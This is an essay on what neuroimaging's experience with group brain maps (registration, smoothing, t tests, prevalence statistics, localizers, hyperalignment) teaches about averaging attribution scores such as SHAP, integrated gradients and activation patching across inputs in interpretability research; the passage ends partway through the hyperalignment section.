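# What neuroimaging's reproducibility crises teach about pooling attributions across inputs

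## How group brain maps and pooled attribution maps are made

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity from outside the skull by detecting the changes in blood oxygen that accompany it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used it to find which parts of the brain respond when people read, remember or make decisions. Many studies combine scans from a group of people into one map and present it as a finding about people in general.

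Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, do something similar. Their basic measurement is the attribution, a number for how much one part of an input (such as a pixel or a word) or one internal part of the network contributed to the output on one particular input. Researchers often average attributions over hundreds of inputs and take the resulting pooled attribution map to show what the model relies on. Brain imaging researchers have longer experience with pooling and the ways it fails. How much of that experience applies to attributions depends on how closely the two procedures match.

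### From single scans to a group brain map

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard workflow. The scanner detects the firing of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more energy, and oxygen-rich blood flows in to supply them, which strengthens the magnetic resonance signal at that spot. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is slow, peaking five or six seconds after a stimulus and taking up to half a minute to settle. It is also faint, usually changing by about 1% of the baseline or less.

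Researchers measure the signal in voxels, cubes of brain about 3 millimetres on each side. The scanner covers the whole brain every two or three seconds, so a single experiment yields hundreds or thousands of readings for each of roughly 100,000 voxels.

A raw reading means little because the brain is always active, so researchers study the contrast between two conditions. For example, a volunteer might alternate between reading words for 20 seconds (condition A) and looking at meaningless symbols for 20 seconds (condition B). Researchers then calculate A − B for each voxel. A region that responds equally to both conditions drops out of the difference, so the result depends as much on the choice of B as on the choice of A.

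Before researchers can compare voxels across people, software corrects each person's images for head movement, then shifts, scales and warps them to fit a standard brain. This puts the images in a common space, where the same coordinates should refer to the same structure in every head. The two main coordinate systems are the Talairach system, which is based on one person's brain, and the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) system, which is based on an average of many people's scans. The same coordinates can refer to different places in the two systems. Poor alignment makes real effects harder to detect, and Soares and colleagues warn that alignment errors that differ systematically between groups can create false effects.

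The software then smooths the image by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a bell-shaped weighting that is typically 5 to 10 millimetres wide. Smoothing suppresses noise and masks leftover differences in anatomy, but it also blurs the image and can shift the peak of an activation or erase a small one.

The analysis proper then fits a separate statistical model to every voxel of every person:

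$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the voxel's series of readings, and $X$ contains the BOLD response predicted for each condition and nuisance factors such as head movement. The coefficients $\beta$ measure how strongly the voxel follows each predicted response, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For person $i$ and voxel $v$, the contrast is $d_i(v) = \beta_A - \beta_B$.

Only at this point do the people come together. In the simplest group analysis, a t test at each voxel compares the average contrast over $n$ people with the spread between them:

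$$t(v) = \frac{\bar d(v)}{s(v)/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d(v)$ is the mean of the $d_i(v)$ and $s(v)$ their standard deviation. A voxel can reach a high $t$ through a large average effect or through a modest one on which people closely agree.

Researchers turn 100,000 values of $t$ into a picture by choosing a threshold, blanking out every voxel below it, colouring the rest by the size of $t$ and laying the colours over an image of the standard brain. Early studies commonly accepted any voxel whose value would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Soares and colleagues point out that 100,000 voxels could then produce up to 100 false positives, and that current practice adjusts the threshold for the number of tests.

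### Scoring one input to a network

Attribution methods start with a single input, just as group brain maps start with a contrast in one person. Four methods produce most of the pooled maps discussed here.

Gradient saliency scores a pixel by how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the network's score $S_c$ for a class such as "dog" and computed, for each pixel $(i,j)$ of a greyscale image $I_0$,

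$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right| \quad \text{at } I = I_0$$

One backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, however, and it can vanish where a feature has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, for example) to the actual input $x$:

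$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the full difference in output between the input and the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In the version called SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, the features of the input enter one at a time, and each earns the change in expected output that its arrival brings. The score is the average over all possible orders of arrival:

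$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ the expected output given only the features in $S$.

These methods can disagree even when calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. A Shapley calculation splits the credit equally, because the output changes only when the second of the two numbers is switched from its baseline value, whichever number that is. An attribution therefore depends on the method and the baseline, much as an fMRI contrast depends on condition B.

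Activation patching scores the inside of the network. The parts in question, called components here, may be single neurons, the attention heads that carry information between words in a language model, larger processing blocks known as MLPs, or the connections (edges) between such parts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in", and then the corrupted prompt again with the activation of one component $e$ copied over from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", the component matters. A common score is the share of the lost performance that the copying restores:

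$$S(e, x) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$LD$ stands for logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". A patching score of 0 means patching restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. Some researchers instead insert corrupted activations into the clean run, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

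Patching is exact but takes a lot of computation, because each edge needs its own run on each input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching avoids these separate runs by estimating each edge's effect as the change in the signal along the edge multiplied by the gradient of the loss where that signal arrives. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that this is almost the same formula as an older method for scoring input words, and that it also suffers from vanishing gradients. They adopted the existing fix, which is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The resulting method, EAP-IG, did best on average when *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared the common techniques.

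### From single scores to a pooled map

Pooling usually means taking the mean. If $e$ stands for any location that can receive a score, whether pixel, token (a word or piece of a word) or component, then the pooled score over $n$ inputs is

$$\hat S(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i)$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the $n$ inputs as a sample from a population, so $\hat S(e)$ estimates the average score over that population (the estimand). Few circuit studies report how uncertain this estimate is.

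After pooling the scores, researchers normally discard those below a threshold. Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, used SHAP on models that predict failures of 5G radio links. They summed each measurement's scores over time, averaged the sums over all samples and dropped the measurements whose average fell below a threshold. Weather data contributed very little, and a version of one model with half the parameters predicted failures better than the original.

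When the scores belong to components, the product of the cut is a circuit: a small subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task after researchers replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from corrupted inputs. The usual measure is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

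where $m$ is performance, $N$ the full network, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the network with every component knocked out. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, offer a typical case. They studied how language models trained on protein sequences recognise repeated segments, averaged the scores of each component over 500 pairs of sequences, ranked the components by absolute score and let the circuit grow from the top until faithfulness passed 85%. For exact repeats that took about 14% of the model's components, for approximate repeats about 17%.

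The details vary between papers. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted an attention head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. Hanna and colleagues built circuits by a greedy search through the scored edges, which gave more faithful results than taking the highest-scoring edges. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers often first rank edges by attribution score, then confirm the selected ones by direct intervention. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani extract a circuit for each input and keep the components that recur in at least a chosen share of those circuits, instead of averaging scores.

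In this example with invented numbers, four components, A to D, receive patching scores on three inputs. The last column shows the result of the t test used in brain imaging, treating the three inputs as if they were three people.

| Component | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Pooled score (mean) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
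| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same scores give different circuits depending on how they are pooled. The pooled map is the column of means, and keeping its top two components gives the circuit {A, B}. The t test would rank C above B, because B's average comes entirely from one input. Taking absolute values before averaging, an option in Papry and colleagues' formula, raises D's average to 0.4 and changes the circuit to {A, D}. Li and Subramani's recurrence rule, applied to the two highest scores on each input with a threshold of one half, gives {A, C}.

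### Which part corresponds to which

The comparison between the two fields rests on the following correspondence.

| | Group brain map | Pooled attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A person | An input |
| Location | A voxel | A pixel, token or component |
| Population | People | Inputs |
| Contrast within a case | Condition A minus condition B | Input against a baseline or corrupted version |
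| Common space | A standard brain | The pixel grid, the token positions or the network's own list of components |
| Smoothing | Weighted average over neighbouring voxels | No standard step |
| Pooling | Mean over people, relative to their spread | Mean over inputs, usually without the spread |
| Cut | Threshold on t | Top scores, often up to a set faithfulness |
| Result | Coloured map | Heat map, ranking or circuit |

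The match between a person and an input needs the most care. Twenty people have twenty different brains, but a trained network is one system that uses the same attention heads on every prompt. In this respect, the inputs are more like stimuli shown to a single brain than like a group of volunteers. Which comparison fits depends on the claim. For a claim about untested prompts, the inputs correspond to people, and the variation among them determines how far the claim generalizes. For a claim about networks of a certain kind, a study of one network has a sample size of one, however many prompts it includes.

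The main controversies over fMRI maps arose between 2009 and 2022. In 2009, researchers reported apparent brain activity in a scanned dead salmon and argued over double dipping, the use of the same data to select a result and to measure it. Alarm over invalid cluster tests followed in 2016, and the many-analysts study in 2020. In 2022, researchers debated how many people a study needs before it can link brain measurements to behaviour. Interpretability researchers borrowed the salmon for the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

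## What an average over inputs does and does not say

A pooled attribution map holds one number per location, and readers use that number to support four different claims. Suppose an attention head has a pooled patching score of 0.5. A reader may conclude that the head's mean effect is not zero, that the head typically matters, that it matters on some inputs, or that it matters on every input. Four more invented components show how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

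| Component | Scores across inputs | Mean | Mean absolute score | Share of inputs with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 on every input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| F | 10 on 5% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| G | +1 on half the inputs, −1 on the other half | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| H | Pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% |

E and F have the same pooled score, although E matters on every input and F on only one in twenty. G's effects cancel out in the signed average, even though G changes the output every time. H has no systematic effect, yet its mean absolute score is higher than E's and F's.

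A significance test on the mean does not distinguish E from F. If F scores 10 on 5 of 100 inputs and 0 on the other 95, the t test used for group brain maps gives a t of about 2.3, enough to reject a mean of zero at the usual 5% level. A non-zero mean implies that some inputs show an effect, but not that most do. The mean can also be zero when every input shows an effect, as in G.

### Signed and absolute pooling

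Cancellation of the kind seen in G is common in language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measured it on prompts that a model must complete with the right one of two names. For each component they calculated a cancellation ratio,

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i S(e, x_i)\right|}{\sum_i \left|S(e, x_i)\right|}$$

which is 0 when all effects point the same way and 1 when they cancel completely. G has a ratio of 1. F has a ratio of 0, so the measure detects cancellation but misses an effect confined to a few inputs.

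Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the size of its average effect, so opposite effects on different inputs can cancel. Their fast gradient-based estimate instead averages absolute values, because estimation errors could combine with cancellation to hide an important component. They then check the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. Averaging absolute values makes sense for this kind of screening because a false alarm adds only one extra check, while an important component that ranks too low may never be checked.

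Without the check, absolute values create a problem of their own. Errors in a signed average tend to cancel, so for unit noise over 100 inputs the typical error is only 0.1. Absolute values cannot cancel. If $Z$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}|Z| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

and more inputs only bring the pooled score closer to 0.80. A real effect of 0.5 on every input, measured with the same noise, would raise the score merely to 0.90. A ranking by mean absolute score can therefore reflect how noisy the scores are more than how large the effects are.

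For SHAP, signed averaging is hardly an option. As *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recalls, the scores on an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X)$$

Averaging both sides over the same population of inputs gives zero, so the signed averages of all the features must sum to zero, however strongly the model depends on each. This constraint doesn't apply to patching scores, because the clean and corrupted prompts come from different sets. The signed mean of patching scores is an ordinary average effect.

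### Global summaries of tables and text

Researchers who work with tabular data mostly pool attributions by averaging their absolute values. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, name the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value as the two most common ways to turn explanations of single cases into a global measure. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of drug-carrying fat particles and the organs they reach, is a typical application. It averages absolute SHAP values over held-out samples for each of three models, then merges the results into a consensus ranking of features.

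Such a ranking has no direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can lead the ranking without any overall tendency to raise or lower the output. Their proof uses a model whose output depends on the square of one feature and, in a straight line, on a second, independent feature. If both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one such model is

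$$f = X_1^2 - 1 + 0.5\,X_2$$

The mean absolute SHAP values are then about 0.97 for $X_1$ and 0.40 for $X_2$. But a straight line fitted to the model's output has a slope of zero for $X_1$, because high and low values both push the output up. A medical measurement that is dangerous at either extreme would behave this way. Kim and colleagues propose reporting the importance score alongside a fitted slope, its uncertainty and a measure of how well the line fits.

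The ranking also combines how large a feature's effects are with how often they occur, as in components E and F. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a model trained on data from 14,407 Americans to predict the risk of death over twenty years. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values gave many medical tests low importance. A plot with one dot per person showed that, for many tests, an abnormal result sharply raised the predicted risk for a small share of people. Some later papers report several numbers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), for example, reports the mean absolute value, measures of direction and linear trend, and the harmonic mean of a feature's rank on each example. Small numbers have the most influence on a harmonic mean, so a feature that ranks first on 5% of examples and fiftieth on the rest scores about 14, while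 its ordinary mean rank is about 48.

A function can depend on a feature whose average absolute score is exactly zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function that depends on both of its features, with data points that all lie on a ring, where the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every data point. The usual SHAP calculation combines feature values from different data points, which produces inputs off the ring, and the function's values there can mask the dependence. Shuffling each column of the data table independently before calculating and averaging the scores fixes this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average then justifies dropping the feature.

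With text, the researcher must also decide how to combine the many occurrences of a word. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, studied this with Anchor, a method that randomly rewords a document many times while keeping one word in place. If the predicted class stays the same in a large enough share of the rewordings, that occurrence of the word counts as an anchor.

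Summing flags over occurrences favors frequent words. Suppose "the" occurs 10,000 times and Anchor wrongly flags it 2% of the time, while "broke" occurs 200 times and Anchor correctly flags it 60% of the time. "The" then scores 200 and "broke" scores 120. Dividing by the number of occurrences reverses the order, but it also gives a perfect score to any word that occurs once and happens to be flagged.

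Mor and colleagues found both patterns in a classifier that sorts Amazon toy reviews into spam and genuine. For genuine reviews, the ten highest-ranked words by count included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". Ranking by share produced rarities such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". Their own formula assumes that a fixed fraction of the flags are mistakes, half of them in the experiments, and subtracts what ordinary word frequency would produce:

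$$\tilde q(w) = 2a^+(w) - a^-(w)$$

where $a^+(w)$ is the word's share of all flagged occurrences and $a^-(w)$ its share of all unflagged ones. This promoted "waste" and "price" and removed "the", though "it" stayed.

They also deleted the top words from the documents and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Ranking by share did worst. Ranking by count did about as well as the new formula, so the case against summing rests mainly on the word lists. A few useless words in a top-twenty list barely affect a deletion test, but they mislead someone who reads the list to find out what the classifier has learned.

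### Counting the cases that show an effect

Brain researchers have an alternative to the mean that addresses the other claims directly. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) propose testing for the effect within each person and then estimating its prevalence, the share of the population that would test positive in the same experiment.

The observed share of positives is too high as an estimate, because some people without a detectable effect test positive by chance. Let $\gamma$ be the prevalence and $\alpha$ the false positive rate of the test on one person. The probability $\theta$ that a randomly chosen person tests positive is then

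$$\theta = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma$$

The last term covers the true positives, and the term before it covers the rest of the population, a fraction $\alpha$ of whom test positive by accident. If $k$ of $n$ people test positive, substituting $k/n$ for $\theta$ and solving gives

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{k/n - \alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Ince and colleagues simulated 50 people whose true effects came from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Each person completed 500 trials, and each trial added noise with a standard deviation of 10. A t test on the 50 personal averages found no evidence of a non-zero population mean, which was correct. But the test within each person, with a false positive rate of 5%, was positive for 32 of the 50. If nobody had an effect, two or three positives would be normal, and the probability of 32 is below one in a thousand trillion. The prevalence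 estimate is

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{0.64 - 0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.62$$

with a 96% interval from 0.47 to 0.76. A large part of the population shows the effect, in opposite directions.

They also simulated the contrast between E and F. In one group of 20 people, everyone's effect was close to 4. In the other, three quarters had an effect near 0 and the rest an effect near 16. The means did not differ significantly, but the estimated prevalence was 61 percentage points higher in the first group.

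Researchers can test each claim about frequency by counting the positive cases. Rejecting the global null, that prevalence is zero, shows that the effect occurs in some cases. Rejecting the majority null, that prevalence is at most one half, shows that it is typical. Donhauser, Florin and Baillet (2018), in *Imaging of neural oscillations with embedded inferential and group prevalence statistics*, applied both tests to magnetic recordings of 17 people watching a moving pattern. Fast gamma rhythms grew stronger in all 17, which puts the prevalence above 83% at the 5% significance level. Slower beta rhythms grew stronger in 8 of the 17. This rules out a prevalence of 22% or less but does not reject the majority null, so Donhauser and colleagues interpreted the result as applying to a subgroup.

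No sample can establish that an effect occurs in every case. Circuit studies commonly use 500 prompts. If all 500 showed the effect, that would put its prevalence above 99.4%, but any exceptions could still be the prompts an auditor most needs to know about.

In another simulation, Ince and colleagues generated brain-wave recordings for 20 people who all had a real response to a stimulus, but whose responses peaked at different times, from 100 to 400 milliseconds after it. Tests within individuals, corrected for the 600 time points searched, gave an estimated prevalence of 1, with an interval from 0.85 to 1. The group t test was not significant at any time point, because too few responses coincided. An average over token positions could miss an effect in the same way if the decisive word is in a different position in each prompt. Estimating prevalence avoids this problem by counting an effect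 anywhere within a chosen window, but it locates the effect less precisely.

### What counts as a test on one input

*Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) mentions deep neural networks among the units across which one could estimate the prevalence of an effect. For a claim about a single network, however, the units are inputs. A person's responses vary slightly from trial to trial, which makes a test within that person possible, but a deterministic network gives the same score each time an input is repeated, so repetition provides no variation for a test within that input.

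The variation has to come from something the researcher changes on purpose. In patching, the natural candidate is the corrupted prompt. Kramár and colleagues built one set of prompts around the choice between "a" and "an", pairing each of ten clean prompts, with objects such as "boat", with ten reference prompts, with objects such as "apple". Every component thus has ten scores on each clean prompt. One could count a clean prompt as positive if at least nine of the ten scores have the same sign. If the signs were as random as coin flips, this would happen 2.1% of the time, so $\alpha = 0.021$. Seven positives among the ten clean prompts would then give a prevalence of

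$$\hat\gamma = \frac{0.7 - 0.021}{0.979} \approx 0.69$$

However, the calculation assumes the tests are independent, and here all the clean prompts share the same ten reference prompts. An unusual reference prompt would affect all ten tests. Drawing new reference prompts for each clean prompt would solve this.

SHAP also allows a test on each input. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the SHAP value of a feature on one input as an average over reference cases drawn from the data, so one can test whether that average differs from zero. But this test accounts only for the error from using a limited number of draws. With enough draws, any input whose SHAP value is not exactly zero will test positive, and the prevalence will approach 100% for almost every feature the model uses.

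Brain studies have the same weakness, because a prevalence figure always depends on how sensitive the experiment is. In the simulated population with a mean of zero, 20 trials per person instead of 500 would produce about 14% positives and a prevalence of 9%. With unlimited trials, prevalence would approach 100%, because hardly anyone's effect is exactly zero. Ince and colleagues therefore also plot the share of the population whose effect exceeds each threshold.

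This version suits networks best. Exact patching on a fixed pair of prompts involves no measurement noise, so the share of inputs with a score above, for example, 0.1 needs no correction for false positives. The only uncertainty comes from sampling the inputs. For component E this share is 100% at a threshold of 0.1 and zero at a threshold of 1, while for F it is 5% at both. The threshold still needs justification, for instance by measuring how large the scores become when no effect is present.

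Anchors already come close to a test of this kind, since each one results from many random rewordings of a single document. The share of a word's occurrences that are anchors is a raw prevalence, with no correction for false positives and no interval. The false positive rate is unknown and probably differs between documents, because nearly every word in a document qualifies as an anchor if the classifier keeps its decision under almost any rewording. If a word occurs once and that occurrence is an anchor, a test with a false positive rate of 5% would give an estimated prevalence of 1, with a 96% interval from about 0.16 to 1. Such an interval would keep "narrower" from displacing "broke".

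Absolute scores cannot be negative. Ince and colleagues point out that testing the mean of such a measure against zero amounts to testing the global null, since one case with a real effect is enough to make the population mean positive. Whitehouse and colleagues recently supplied the first confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value, which standard methods could not handle because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Their intervals describe the relationship in the data, not a particular trained model. Even for a trained model, an interval that excludes zero would show only that the feature matters on some inputs.

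### When the mean is the right quantity

The mean is still the right measure for many questions. If removing F lowers the score by 10 points on 50 of 1,000 requests, and removing E lowers it by half a point on all 1,000, both removals lower the total by 500 points. An engineer deciding which component to prune has no reason to prefer one over the other if only overall performance matters. The engineers who dropped low-scoring measurements from their 5G failure predictor were making this kind of decision, and the average worked well for them.

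The signed mean also has a precise interpretation for scores that add up across games, such as Shapley values. Averaging these scores over several inputs gives the same result as averaging the payoffs and scoring once. A median or a count of positive scores does not have this property. *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019) uses additivity to explain a single prediction through a weighted average of the attributions for the training examples that influenced it most.

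If cancellation is a concern, one can average a different quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that SAGE, a global relative of SHAP, scores each feature by its contribution to the model's performance over the whole dataset. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* analyses a version that values a set of features by the negative of the expected squared error when predicting the model's output from those features alone. The scores add up to the variance of the model's output, and positive and negative effects no longer cancel. If the output consisted only of G's +1 and −1, SAGE would assign G the entire variance of 1.

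A SAGE score of zero means that learning the feature's value never changes the expected output, whatever other features are known. A positive score is weaker evidence, because a feature the model ignores can score above zero if it is correlated with one the model uses. SAGE is also an average, so it cannot distinguish a moderate effect on every input from a large effect on a few.

Unlike the mean, prevalence requires enough data to detect the effect in each case separately, and it cannot combine weak evidence across cases. When Ince and colleagues simulated a population with a true mean of 1 and only 20 trials per person, 11 of 50 people tested positive. That gives an estimated prevalence of 18%, which is low largely because the individual tests were weak. The t test on the mean still detected the effect, with a p value of 0.008, although the 11 positives were even stronger evidence against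 the global null.

Whether to use the mean or the prevalence depends on the purpose of the analysis. The mean is the right estimand for the expected loss from removing a component. But an auditor looking for a component that causes a serious failure on one request in twenty can't tell from a mean of 0.5 whether the effect is concentrated in a few requests. Ince, Kay and Schyns recommend reporting both measures, ideally with the variation between cases. This takes little extra work in attribution studies, because calculating the mean already requires a score for every input.

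## Bringing maps into a common space before averaging

Averaging over cases assumes that a location refers to the same thing in every case. If a voxel falls inside the hand area of one brain and beside it in another, the group map mixes two different measurements. The same can happen with a pixel position across photographs or the fifth token across prompts.

### Fitting scans to a standard brain

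Registration, the step that fits each scan to a standard brain, usually has a linear and a nonlinear stage. The linear stage shifts, rotates, scales and shears the whole image at once, moving a point $x$ in the scan to

$$x' = Ax + b$$

The matrix $A$ and the shift $b$ together contain only 12 numbers. They can give every head the same size and orientation, but they cannot move one fold of the cortex relative to the next. The nonlinear stage therefore adds a displacement $u(x)$ that differs from place to place:

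$$x' = Ax + b + u(x)$$

Software searches for the displacement $u$ that makes the warped scan most similar to the standard brain, and a penalty on abrupt changes in $u$ keeps neighbouring tissue together.

Maps of single people need much less alignment than this. In *Single Session Imaging of Cerebellum at 7 Tesla*, Batson, Petridou and colleagues (2015) moved one anatomical landmark to the origin and rotated each scan by eye until it roughly matched the Talairach and MNI orientation. They warped the scans only for their group analysis. They point out that the exact position of a function in the cerebellum varies between people, so group studies show larger active areas than individuals have.

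Finer warping does not solve this problem, because it matches anatomy, not function. Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions* (2019) that areas for higher functions are only loosely tied to anatomical structures. Language, for instance, depends mainly on the left hemisphere in some people and on the right in others, and no smooth warp can move a region from one side to the other.

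In *Fast reproducible identification and large-scale databasing of individual functional cognitive networks*, Pinel, Thirion and colleagues (2007) examined how well activations coincide after registration. They scanned 81 volunteers for five minutes each while the volunteers pressed buttons, read, listened and calculated, then marked the active voxels in each person and overlaid the maps. Few voxels were active in more than a third of the volunteers. Even in the left motor cortex, overlap peaked at about 66% during right-hand movements. One area in the left temporal lobe, where about 27% of the volunteers overlapped during calculation, did not appear in the group map.

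Pinel and colleagues then looked for each person's own activation peak near each group peak. They now found the motor area in 90% of people and a parietal area for calculation in 93%. The positions of such peaks had a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 4 millimetres.

Variation in the location of an active region can be enough to reduce the overlap between people to one third. Suppose everyone has an active region shaped like a ball 10 millimetres across, and its centre varies between people with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres along each axis. Only 33% of the regions cover the average centre, which is the best-covered point. If the balls are 16 millimetres across, 74% of them cover it.

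Some of the scatter is noise from such a short scan. Pinel and colleagues scanned two people for 30 minutes, and peaks from the first five minutes lay on average 6 millimetres from their final positions, about as far as different people's peaks lie from the group average. But some of the scatter reflects real differences between people. When 13 volunteers returned for another session, two scans of the same person were more alike than scans of different people.

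Li and colleagues tested whether individual maps improve the match between people, using data from 677 people. They started from a group atlas of 116 regions and adjusted the borders to each person's brain activity at rest. They found 92 of these regions in everyone. They then averaged each person's task activation within each region and correlated the resulting patterns between pairs of people. In five of six tasks, the patterns were significantly more alike with individual borders than with atlas borders. With individual borders, groups of 20 to 50 people also showed more of the areas found in the full sample. Differences in layout accounted for only part of the differences in task activation, however, as the two correlated at 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance.

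### Locating the region in each person

A functional localizer is a short extra scan that finds a region separately in each person's brain. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which volunteers read sentences and lists of invented words such as "tuping" and "prell". The contrast is sentences minus invented words. The researchers lay five large zones over each person's brain. These zones come from the overlapping maps of 220 other people and are wide enough to contain the language areas wherever they lie. Within each zone, the researchers select the 10% of voxels with the highest t values for that person. They then measure how the selected voxels respond in other scans and average these responses across people, region by region.

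Registration still places the zones, but it no longer has to match individual voxels. This works because the regions lie in roughly the same place in virtually every healthy person, although their exact position varies considerably (*An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*). A fixed rule such as the top 10% also avoids picking regions by hand, which depends heavily on the expert's knowledge (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016, *A Multi-Atlas Labeling Approach for Identifying Subject-Specific Functional Regions of Interest*).

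The method has its own alignment problem, because the voxels that respond in the localizer must be essentially the same ones that respond in the main experiment. In *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009) warn that the analysis loses sensitivity and gives biased results if the region's measured position shifts between scans of the same person.

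A more basic objection is that a localizer would find a language region even in a brain where nothing responds to sentences, because every zone has a top 10%. Repeating the measurement partly answers this objection, because voxels that stood out by chance will not respond more to sentences in the next scan. Tuckute and colleagues also point out that when researchers group voxels by how their activity rises and falls together at rest, with no sentences presented, the resulting regions closely correspond to the ones the localizer finds.

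That evidence supports the language network, but not localizers in general. Even in the language network, a shared response to one contrast does not prove that regions do the same job. The contrast also marks a sixth region, the left angular gyrus, which Tuckute and colleagues leave out because studies increasingly suggest that it behaves differently from the other five.

### Aligning responses instead of places

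Suppose two neighbouring voxels in one person respond to faces with the values (1, 0) and to houses with (0, 1). In another person the voxels have swapped roles, so faces give (0, 1) and houses (1, 0). Averaging by position gives (0.5, 0.5) for both faces and houses, so the group map shows no difference, although each person's voxels separate the two perfectly. Swapping the second person's two voxels before averaging restores the difference.

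Hyperalignment finds such transformations for thousands of voxels at once. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, arrange each person's data in a table $B_i$ with one row per stimulus or moment of the recording and one column per voxel. They then look for a matrix $R_i$ for each person that brings the tables as close as possible to their common average $M$:

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert B_iR_i - M\rVert_F, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_iR_i$$

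The double bars measure the total size of the differences. In the standard version, $R_i$ may only rotate or reflect the data, which preserves the distances between a person's response patterns. If faces and houses evoked very different patterns before the transformation, they still do afterwards. The algorithm aligns each person to the average of those already aligned and repeats the process.

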